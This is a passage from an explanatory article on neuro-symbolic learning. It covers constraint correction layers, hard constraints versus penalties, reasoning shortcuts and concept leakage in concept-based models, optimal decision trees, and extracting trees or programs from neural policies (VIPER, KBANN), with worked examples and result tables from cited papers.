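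The developer chooses the order in which the layer fixes the variables, and different orders can produce different outputs that all obey the rule. If the layer first fixes the object as moving, the object cannot be a traffic light, so the output becomes a moving car.

An early choice could also leave no permitted value for a later variable. If traffic lights are always still and anything crossing the road is moving, an object labelled as a crossing traffic light can be neither still nor moving. Before training, a program therefore combines the rules to derive new ones, such as "a traffic light is not crossing". The number of derived rules can grow very quickly.

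The correction can interfere with training. In the example, "still" gets 0.505 whether the network gave it 0.45 or 0.05, so the loss on the corrected output does not push the network to improve. Konathala and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which helps the network learn while the layer provides the guarantee.

In one of their experiments, networks had to find a route across a 30-by-30 grid map from the video game Warcraft. With their layer, every output was a valid path. Methods that approximate the logical reasoning produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, and earlier methods that guarantee valid outputs ran out of time. On Sudoku, networks with the layer completed 66% of boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best scalable alternative.

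An output that obeys the rules is not necessarily better. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with random rules and compared several ways of obeying them. CCN+ is a successor to the 2021 layer. The solver searches for the combination of labels that obeys the rules with the fewest changes.

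| Rules per label | Violations without correction | Change in accuracy with CCN+ | Change in accuracy with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.46% | +1.02% | +3.86% |
| 3 | 8.68% | +0.02% | +2.90% |
| 4 | 4.04% | −1.58% | +1.60% |

Finding the nearest legal combination therefore seems worthwhile, at least on small tasks, but it requires a solver for every prediction and is NP-hard in general. A third approach predicted the labels one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. With two rules per label, it raised accuracy by 7.48% and broke the rules only 1.12% of the time, without being given them. It can't guarantee that its predictions follow the rules, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with the solver.

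### Giving forbidden combinations zero probability

Correcting only the top label has a weakness. In the traffic light example, a program that draws its answer at random from the corrected probabilities would still choose "moving" 49.5% of the time. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that instead gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero.

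The layer multiplies the probability of each combination by 1 if it obeys the rules and by 0 if it does not, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the earlier example, where exactly one of the statements A, B and C is true, the permitted combinations had probabilities of 0.504, 0.054 and 0.014, which add up to 0.572. Dividing by this total gives about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02. The semantic loss uses the same total, but only as a penalty during training, so it leaves some probability on forbidden combinations.

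Like the semantic loss, the layer compiles the rules into a circuit to avoid listing every combination, but it adds a second circuit for the probabilities. If the two circuits have matching structures, a program can multiply them into a single circuit and compute the total in time proportional to that circuit's size. The probability circuit can also represent labels that tend to occur together, whereas the semantic loss treats them as independent.

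In principle the rules can combine AND, OR and NOT in any way, but compiling them can be intractable, as with the semantic loss. Konathala and colleagues say that two earlier methods with a guarantee, including this layer, fail to scale to tasks like theirs.

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the idea to continuous outputs, such as positions, by replacing the sum with an integral. Its tests include drone footage of people and vehicles, with buildings and obstacles as forbidden regions. It argues that even a 0.001% chance of a violation can be harmful in autonomous driving. At that rate, a system that makes ten predictions a second would break a rule about once every three hours.

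### Hard constraints and penalties compared

Min and Azizan trained networks of the same size on three tasks, some with a penalty and others with their correction layer. The first task was to learn a curve that must avoid certain regions. The second was to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The third was to steer a vehicle around two obstacles while keeping an objective function low.

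| Task | Method | Error or cost (lower is better) | Largest violation | Running time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 ms | 3.9 s |
| Curve | Layer | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 ms | 5.6 s |
| Optimisation | Penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms | 78 s |
| Optimisation | Layer | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 ms | 1,344 s |
| Steering | Penalty | 480 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms | 255 min |
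| Steering | Layer | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms | 370 min |

On the curve, the model with the penalty had a larger error than the model without it, whose error was 1.85. The training points covered only the range from −1.2 to 1.2, so the penalty did not cover the rest of the test range, which ran from −2 to 2. On the optimisation problems, the penalty model violated all 50 equations, but only slightly. In the steering task, the vehicle with the layer kept its full safety margin, but obeying the rule raised the cost of its route by 8%.

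The layer was 6 to 18 times slower to run, but a conventional solver took 1,182 ms on the optimisation problems. Training took up to 17 times longer.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports a similar result for a chemical distillation process with nine outputs and four linear equations. A network with a correction layer satisfied the equations up to rounding error and was more accurate than an unconstrained network. A network trained with a penalty still violated the equations.

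The rules in these experiments were correct, which matters for accuracy. If the permitted set is convex and contains the right answer, moving an output to the nearest permitted point can't take it further from that answer. For example, if the true risks are (0.1, 0.3), correcting a prediction of (0.3, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.25) reduces the squared error from 0.05 to 0.025.

### Poor models with legal outputs

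A correction layer can hide a bad model. The raw risks (0.52, 0.48) and (0.9, 0.1) both become (0.5, 0.5), but the second pair breaks the constraint by so much that something has probably gone wrong. Without the layer, a doctor might notice. A violation rate of 0% doesn't show that the model is good, because an untrained network with the layer would also achieve it. Researchers also know little about how well training works when the layer changes the output a lot, according to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026).

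Violations are therefore a poor way to judge a constrained model, but this doesn't justify removing the layer. Developers can record the raw output and the size of each correction (about 0.03 for the first pair and 0.57 for the second), and send cases with large corrections to a person. They can also measure the accuracy of the raw outputs, and penalise large corrections during training, as Konathala and colleagues do.

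### Mistaken rules

Enough contrary data can outweigh a wrong rule imposed as a penalty, but not one imposed as a hard constraint. A digit classifier built to ignore 180-degree rotations will never tell a 6 from a 9. Driving software with the rule "traffic lights do not move" will mislabel a temporary light on a moving trailer every time. Rules can also conflict, as *Machine learning with requirements* points out, and a correction layer has nothing to return if no output satisfies them all. Before using such a layer, developers should check that every input has at least one permitted output.

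The usual reply is to reserve hard constraints for rules that follow from definitions, such as the order of the diabetes risks, and for limits that people choose to impose regardless of the data. A penalty is safer for a rule that is only usually true. Developers can edit an explicit rule in an output layer without retraining, although the network may then perform less well. Changing a rule built into the weights or the structure requires retraining.

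Labelled examples can reveal a mistaken rule before training starts, because a correction layer would change any correct label that breaks one.

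## Checking that the model learned the intended concepts

A model can apply a correct rule to the wrong facts. Suppose driving software follows the rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The camera supplies only pixels, so a network has to detect whether either is present. Researchers call meaningful intermediate variables such as "red light" and "pedestrian" concepts. The rule protects pedestrians only if the network's "pedestrian" concept responds to pedestrians.

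### Predicting concepts first

A neuro-symbolic predictor uses a neural network to estimate the concepts, then applies known rules to them to derive the label. The best-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. In a standard exercise, the input is two pictures of handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits and the label is their sum. The training examples usually include only the sum, because labelling concepts is expensive.

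DeepProbLog calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that leads to it:

P(label) = sum of P(combination) over all combinations for which the rules give that label

For two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, the rule "the label is a XOR b" makes the label 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to a = 1 and 0.2 to b = 1, the combination (1, 0) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and (0, 1) has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the label 1 has probability 0.74. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels more probable. The semantic loss uses the same kind of sum, but only as a penalty.

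A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first, but usually learns the step from concepts to label from data. People label the concepts in the training examples, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. The final prediction uses only the concepts, so a doctor who spots a missed bone spur can correct that value and get a new prediction (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). If a network only reported concepts alongside its answer, correcting them would not change the answer. In the paper's tests, concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and corrections improved them substantially. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that choosing carefully which concepts to correct can reduce errors more than tenfold for the same number of corrections.

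With both designs, a person can read the concepts, the reasoning can follow known rules, and a verifier can check that reasoning over a few concepts instead of thousands of pixels. These benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Now suppose the network inverts both concepts, giving a = 1 a probability of 0.1 and b = 1 a probability of 0.8. The combination (1, 0) has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and (0, 1) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so label 1 still has probability 0.74.

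| True a, b | Network's a, b | True label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every label is right and every concept is wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible case.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the model fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts do not match the true ones. Training tends to remove ordinary mistakes because they make the predicted labels less accurate, but correcting a reasoning shortcut would not improve the fit to the labels.

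The loan network has the same weakness. Suppose a second network reads x1 and x2 from scanned bank statements and passes them to the loan formula. For real applicants the score depends only on x1 + x2, so if the second network misreads (0.4, 0.9) as (0.5, 0.8), the score is still 0.8. The lender makes the same decision, but tells an applicant who missed 40% of payments that they missed 50%.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortcut does no harm if people want only accurate labels that obey the rules. The harm comes when somebody interprets the concepts or reuses them. For example, a car whose network classifies pedestrians as red lights stops correctly for both. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance, with a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

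### What makes shortcuts possible

In the XOR task, the label 0 comes from (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the label 1 from (0, 1) or (1, 0). A network that processes the whole input together can map each combination to either member of its pair without changing the label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 perfect solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts. With three concepts, there are 65,536 perfect solutions.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) identify four conditions that determine this number, one of which is the rules. If the label were 2a + b, only one combination of a and b would give each label, so there would be no shortcuts. If it were a OR b, three combinations would share the label 1.

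Whether a network learns the intended concepts also depends on which combinations appear in the training data. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

The training objective matters too. For example, if it also rewards the model for reconstructing the pictures from the concepts, the model scores worse when it reads two different digits as the same one. The last condition is the structure of the network. If the same network reads a and b separately, it must treat them alike, which leaves the XOR task with only one shortcut, the reversal. For the sum of two bits, this restriction removes all shortcuts.

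### How often models learn them

In their first experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of model: DeepProbLog, a network with the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic to turn rules into penalties. The training data contained every combination of concepts. The researchers kept 30 nearly perfect models of each type for each task. On the XOR of three bits, all of them had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the networks with the semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one.

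When the researchers made the models read each concept separately, none learned a shortcut. Separate reading would not rule out a shortcut for the XOR of two bits, because a model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the right XOR. With three bits, the same mistake flips the XOR, so the model's answers would not match the labels.

The second experiment used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. With these pairs, the models could read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. All the models read the digits separately. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, first for labels and then for concepts. An F1 score falls when a model misses true cases or reports false ones.

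| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction of the pictures | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Reward for using all concepts equally | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and equal use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
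| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single addition solved the problem. A developer who compared the models only by their label predictions would have chosen the semantic-loss model, whose concepts stayed poor throughout. That model predicts labels with an extra neural layer instead of the rules, which probably makes it easier to predict the right labels from bad concepts.

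The third experiment used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because many of the human-supplied labels for the relevant concepts were wrong.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

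Shortcuts depend largely on the rules and the data, so a builder can search for them before training a model. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this search as a constraint problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They look for mappings that give each kind of picture a concept name and satisfy the constraints set by the rules and training examples. Any such mapping other than the intended one is a shortcut.

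For example, suppose the pictures show the digits 0 to 3, and the training data contain only the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If each picture must get a different name, there are eight solutions, because the picture of 0 can get any of the four names, which fixes the name for the picture of 3, and the pictures of 1 and 2 can take the remaining two names in either order. The extra solutions come from symmetries, which are ways of exchanging names that still satisfy every constraint.

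One test for shortcuts is to check that swapping any two names breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues proved that a task without shortcuts always passes this test, but a task with shortcuts can pass it too. Suppose three pictures show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each number is one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but the wrong readings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy every rule.

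The program uses a logic solver to look for any alternative solution. If the solver finds none, that proves the task has no shortcuts of the kind it searched for. This check is coNP-complete, so it could take very long in the worst case, but each of the eight benchmark tasks took about half a second or less. The solver stopped counting alternative solutions at 10,000.

| Task | Kinds of output | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with a different name for each output |
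|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums with five digits, four examples | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Real driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

These counts depend on assumptions about the network and on the examples used. The check finds one shortcut for XOR instead of 15 because it assumes that the network reads each bit the same way, whatever the other bit is. The last column also assumes that the network never uses one name for two outputs, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The counts for the driving scenes come from only a few invented examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

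When the solver finds shortcuts, another program adds constraints that each fix the meaning of one output. One constraint was enough for XOR. The driving scenes needed 21, one for every output, and the program failed on another driving task. In practice, the builder can fix a meaning by labelling examples. In the problem with the digits 0 to 3, labelling the picture of 0 leaves two of the eight solutions, and also labelling the picture of 1 leaves only the correct one.

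### Leakage through concept values

Concept labels prevent many shortcuts, but a model can predict labelled concepts correctly and still misuse them. Suppose two bird species are equally common and both have red wings. Knowing only that a bird has red wings, nobody could identify its species with better than 50% accuracy. But a network might give "red wings" a probability of 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other. Both values count as "yes", yet the final step can separate the species perfectly by splitting at 0.9.

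This is called concept leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. Here the leakage is 50 percentage points. The leakage also makes corrections harmful. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are red and sets the value to 1, the model assigns every bird to the first species and its accuracy falls to 50%.

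*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this *task leakage*, in which a concept's value carries extra information about the label, from *inter-concept leakage*, in which it carries extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both for four types of model, with one training run each. A model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts had the lowest scores, 0.0017 for task leakage and zero for inter-concept leakage. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts, so testers should also check that changing a concept changes the prediction.

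One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step, as in the "hard" models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Another is to train the final step separately on the true concepts, one of three training methods listed in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). The final step is then never trained on the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, so it can't learn to exploit it. Either remedy would reduce the bird model's accuracy to about 50%, which correctly shows that it needs another concept, such as beak shape.

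### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label some concepts | People's time | Concept score on driving scenes rose from 39.4 to 60.5 | Unlabelled combinations can still go wrong |
| Train on several tasks | Labels for every task | Concept scores rose from 0 with sums alone to at least 98.3 with sums and products | The tasks must complement each other |
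| Reconstruct the input | A second network | No gain by itself on even and odd digits | Allows one-to-one swaps |
| Add rules | Expert time | One constraint removed the only XOR shortcut | Some tasks have no more rules to add |
| Read objects separately | Finding each object in the input | Shortcuts fell from 82.9–100% of models to none | Can leave a shared reversal |
| Report uncertainty | Training several networks | Affected concepts get lower confidence | Does not correct them |

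Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it can require many labels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derived a formula for the number of perfect solutions available to an unrestricted network. For the XOR of three bits, there are 65,536. Perfect reconstruction alone reduces these to 576, while labelling six of the eight bit combinations, three for each XOR value, reduces them to 16. Using both leaves only the correct solution. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are more than two million combinations. Fewer labels are needed if the network processes each object separately, because a label for one digit then applies wherever that digit appears. Developers can also get labels from large pretrained models, but these make mistakes even on basic concepts.

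Extra tasks help only if they rule out the remaining shortcuts. In the earlier examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a model that must also predict whether the first digit is larger can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Asking for the product instead also leaves a shortcut, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write in their 2026 overview that the product leaves only the correct reading. The solver described above could catch such an error before anyone collects labels.

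Adding a rule can take little effort when an expert knows one that separates the confused concepts. For instance, the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once stops a model from classifying pedestrians as red lights, provided the data include pedestrians next to green lights. A similar rule for addition would change what addition means.

Rules can also create shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier trained without any labelled 6s but given the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The classifier can obey this rule by never answering "9" for an upside-down picture, so it may never learn what a 6 looks like. Linking each network output to a single logical statement significantly reduced shortcuts on handwritten digits compared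 with methods that use soft probabilities.

If some shortcuts remain, the model's uncertainty can at least show which concepts are unreliable. BEARS trains several networks, typically five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. For the XOR input (1, 0), half might predict the concepts (1, 0) and half (0, 1). Their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, while the label is certain. A single network that treats the concepts as independent cannot represent this, because two probabilities of 0.5 would also give (1, 1) a probability of 0.25, and that combination has the wrong label. People can use the averaged probabilities to label the most uncertain concepts first. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that a concept is reliable, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

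If a network always swaps two concepts, the builder can correct it after training by comparing its outputs with a few labelled examples and renaming the concepts. Renaming doesn't help when the network gives pedestrians and red lights the same value.

### Proofs about misread concepts

A specification written over concepts has all these problems too. Checking the four rows of the truth table proves that the reasoning step outputs a XOR b. The proof also holds for the reversed network, because it is about the values the network assigns to a and b, which may differ from the true ones. If an engineer connects an alarm to the reversed network's a and proves that it sounds whenever a = 1, the alarm will sound exactly when the true a is 0.

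The same applies to the network that reads bank statements. Suppose the lender adds a rule to refuse anyone who missed more than 45% of payments, and proves that the program always follows it. If the network reads the statement of an applicant at (0.5, 0.5) as (0.3, 0.4), the program grants the loan without breaking the proved rule. This error would also change the old score, so training might have removed it. Reading (0.5, 0.8) as (0.4, 0.9) would leave the old score unchanged, and the new rule would also fail to refuse that applicant.

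With a limit of 30%, a shortcut could also change the decision. An applicant at (0.35, 0.35) and the misreading (0.2, 0.5) both score 0.2, so the old labels would never reveal the error. The new rule should refuse this applicant, but the program receives a missed-payment value of 20% and grants the loan.

The lender can detect such errors by comparing the network's readings with statements that people have checked, including those with unusual combinations of missed and late payments. This comparison measures the error rate for the concepts, and the proof about the rule becomes less useful as that rate rises.

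## Using a small readable model, or extracting one from a network

Even when every concept means what its name suggests, a person still has to follow how the model gets from those concepts to a decision. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get a model people can follow. Developers can search directly among models of a readable type, or train an opaque model and convert it into a readable one.

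### Training a small decision tree

A decision tree for the lender might have four leaves:

| Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|
| x2 below 0.375 | accept |
| x2 from 0.375 up to 0.75, x1 below 0.2 | accept |
| x2 from 0.375 up to 0.75, x1 at least 0.2 | refuse |
| x2 at least 0.75 | refuse |

Decision trees are usually trained with greedy methods, which choose the split that best separates the training examples, then repeat this within each branch. Suppose the right answer is a XOR b, and a third feature, c, matches the answer in a random 60% of cases. Splitting on a or b alone doesn't help, so a greedy method splits on c first. It then has to split on both a and b under each branch, which makes eight leaves, while the best tree uses only a and b and has four.

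Optimal methods consider the whole tree. They minimise

share of training errors + λ × number of leaves

so with λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the examples. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, but a program can rule out many candidates without examining them. Once it has a tree that scores 0.11, for example, it can discard every tree with more than 11 leaves, because the leaves alone would cost at least 0.12.

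In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that greedy trees are on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. Optimal methods do not scale well to hundreds of features or to deep trees. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree, so their method searches thoroughly there and greedily further down. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

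Researchers have disagreed about whether optimal trees also do better on new data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that on average they are smaller and more accurate than greedy ones, provided that developers tune their settings. The choice of objective also affects accuracy. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compared three optimisation methods on tic-tac-toe positions, using trees with 16 leaves each. The method that penalises leaves reached 90.9% accuracy and the others 86.9% and 82.4%, partly because one of the others used some of its leaves on splits that repeated earlier ones.

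### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs and gives all of them the same decision. To verify a tree, a program finds the leaves whose boxes overlap the inputs in the specification and checks their decisions against it.

Suppose the lender wants the tree to accept every applicant with x1 up to 0.1 and x2 up to 0.7. The tree does this, because these applicants reach only the two "accept" leaves. However, the tree does not accept everyone with x2 up to 0.38, because an applicant at (0.3, 0.38) reaches a "refuse" leaf.

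Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that the time to verify the robustness of one tree grows linearly with its size. For ensembles, which combine many trees, the problem is NP-complete. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so 100 trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because the leaves' input regions don't overlap. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains a restricted kind of ensemble that a program can verify efficiently.

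### Additive models

A tree that tests one feature at a time is a poor fit for the loan network, whose decisions depend on a sum. An additive model suits it better. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2)

A person can plot each curve and read off what a feature contributes. With f1(x1) = x1, f2(x2) = x2, b = 0 and a refusal threshold of 0.75, this model makes the same decision as the network for every real applicant.

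Additive models are also easy to check when each feature has its own range. The highest possible score is b plus the highest value of each curve within its feature's range. For x1 up to 0.1 and x2 up to 0.7, that is 0.8, so the model refuses the applicant at (0.1, 0.7). If a condition such as x1 ≤ x2 links the features, the curves may not be able to reach their highest values together. The total is still a valid upper limit, but the true maximum may be lower.

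In an additive model, the effect of one feature can't depend on another, so the score can't equal a XOR b. Developers can add terms for pairs of features, but readers then have to interpret surfaces as well as curves.

### Copying a network into a tree with VIPER

Training a small model directly sometimes doesn't produce a good one. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. The function that chooses the actions is called a policy. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing method of training decision trees on the cart-pole task, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. After 200,000 attempts, the method had reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200.

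Their own method, VIPER, trains a neural network first and uses it as a teacher:

1. Run the network on the task several times and record the states it encounters.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose.
3. Draw a training set from all the states collected so far, favouring those where a mistake costs most.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set with CART, a standard greedy method.
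5. Run the new tree on the task, add the states it encounters, and repeat from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The tree has to choose some of the actions during data collection because its mistakes lead to states that the network never reaches. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover from those states.

VIPER weights each state by the total reward the network predicts for its own action minus the total it predicts for the worst action. Suppose that for a car approaching an obstacle, the predicted totals are 100 for braking and 0 for accelerating, while on an empty road they are 98 and 100. The weights are 100 and 2, so VIPER samples the first state 50 times as often. Bastani and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for a related method that uses the same idea, but it doesn't cover decision trees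 and so doesn't apply to VIPER.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Reward, tree / network | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 / 21 | Same action for small changes around five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 / 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 / 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 / 4,189 | None |

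The weighting made the tree much smaller. Without it, a tree that played Atari Pong perfectly needed 7,967 nodes. Each robustness check on the tree took under three seconds, whereas Reluplex, an early verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states for a separately trained network and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The cart-pole proof applies only to a linear approximation of the equations of motion. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree always brings the pole back to rest. Neither the tree nor the network it copied did so. Both earned perfect rewards, but the reward only required the pole not to fall. They succeeded when the tree instead copied a conventional controller designed for stability. That proof used a closer approximation and covered only states near the resting position.

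*MAVIPER* (2022) extends the approach to several agents acting together. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used a simpler method to copy networks for ten control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Most trees did about as well as their networks, and one did better. On the two hardest tasks, the trees scored much lower than their networks, with 5,023 against 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking task.

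### Searching for a short program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, also used a network as a teacher, but searched for a short program. A person first writes a sketch, which limits the form the program can take. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between standard engineering controllers. The search tries program structures that fit the sketch and tunes their constants to imitate the network. Like VIPER, it also adds training examples from situations the program itself gets into.

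The resulting program for the accelerator uses two of the 29 available sensors. It aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

The programs took 62 seconds a lap on one track, compared with 54 for the networks, and 159 compared with 110 on a harder one. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the accelerator setting changes by less than 0.49 in one step. They also proved limits on the size of the program's outputs, but these were of little use because the simulator already enforces tighter ones.

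The programs completed four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all of them. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Of 15 trained on the harder track, only four learned to complete it, but all four also completed both of its test tracks. Of the 13 that learned the easier track, about 70% to 75% completed each of its two test tracks. Being able to read and check programs is therefore a stronger reason to use them than how well they transfer.

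Extracting a program from a network is difficult when the network has learned behaviour that no short program can express. PROPEL, a 2019 successor, keeps the network's behaviour close to what a program can imitate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two versions of PROPEL, one that produces programs and one that produces trees.

Language models can now write the programs. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used one to write Python controllers for hot steel rolling, where a machine presses a slab thinner in several passes. The model revised each controller based on its performance in a simulator. The best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten one. An automatic prover showed that all 174 controllers in the final collection meet three safety requirements, such as never pressing the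 slab thinner than its target.

The best controller still failed on 5 of 42 new jobs. In one failure, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the limit, so the program skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the program repeated this output until time ran out. None of the specifications required the controller to make progress. The prover also mistakenly treated a changing quantity as constant at first, which let it "prove" another property for 63 controllers.

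### Inserting and extracting rules

Copying a network into a tree or a program is a form of rule extraction. The reverse, rule insertion, includes the penalties and hard constraints described earlier. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2024), Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues reviewed 132 extraction methods and 117 insertion methods, and presented the two approaches as complementary.

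In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks). KBANN turns rules into the starting weights of a network, trains it on examples, and extracts revised rules from the trained network.

Take the lender's old rule: refuse anyone who missed more than 30% of payments, unless the missed payments fell within a single month. Three yes-or-no inputs describe an applicant:

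- A: missed more than 30% of payments
- B: missed them all within a single month
- C: has a guarantor, who will repay the loan if the applicant can't

A unit that outputs "refuse" when its total is above zero can represent the rule with weights of 4 for A and −4 for B, and a bias of −2. The total is 2 when A is true and B is false, and negative otherwise. C starts with a weight of zero because the rule doesn't mention it.

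Suppose training on old loans changes the weights to 4.1, −0.3 and −3.9, and the bias to −2.1. Rounding gives 4, 0, −4 and −2, which corresponds to the rule "refuse anyone who missed more than 30%, unless they have a guarantor". This rule matches the trained unit on all eight combinations of inputs. The lender can see that training added the exception for guarantors and dropped the one for single-month cases. If the records contain hardly any single-month cases, an expert may decide that the dropped exception is still right, restore it by setting its weight to −4, and train again.

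The cycle uses data to correct the experts' rules and lets experts fix what the network learned wrongly from the data. But the inserted weights are only a starting point, so training can undo a correction. If the lender needs the exception to hold, it has to make the exception a hard constraint or use the corrected rules, rather than the network, to make decisions. Rules extracted from a large network also may not match it everywhere, because with 100 inputs it is impossible to check every combination of values.

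### Disagreement between a network and its copy

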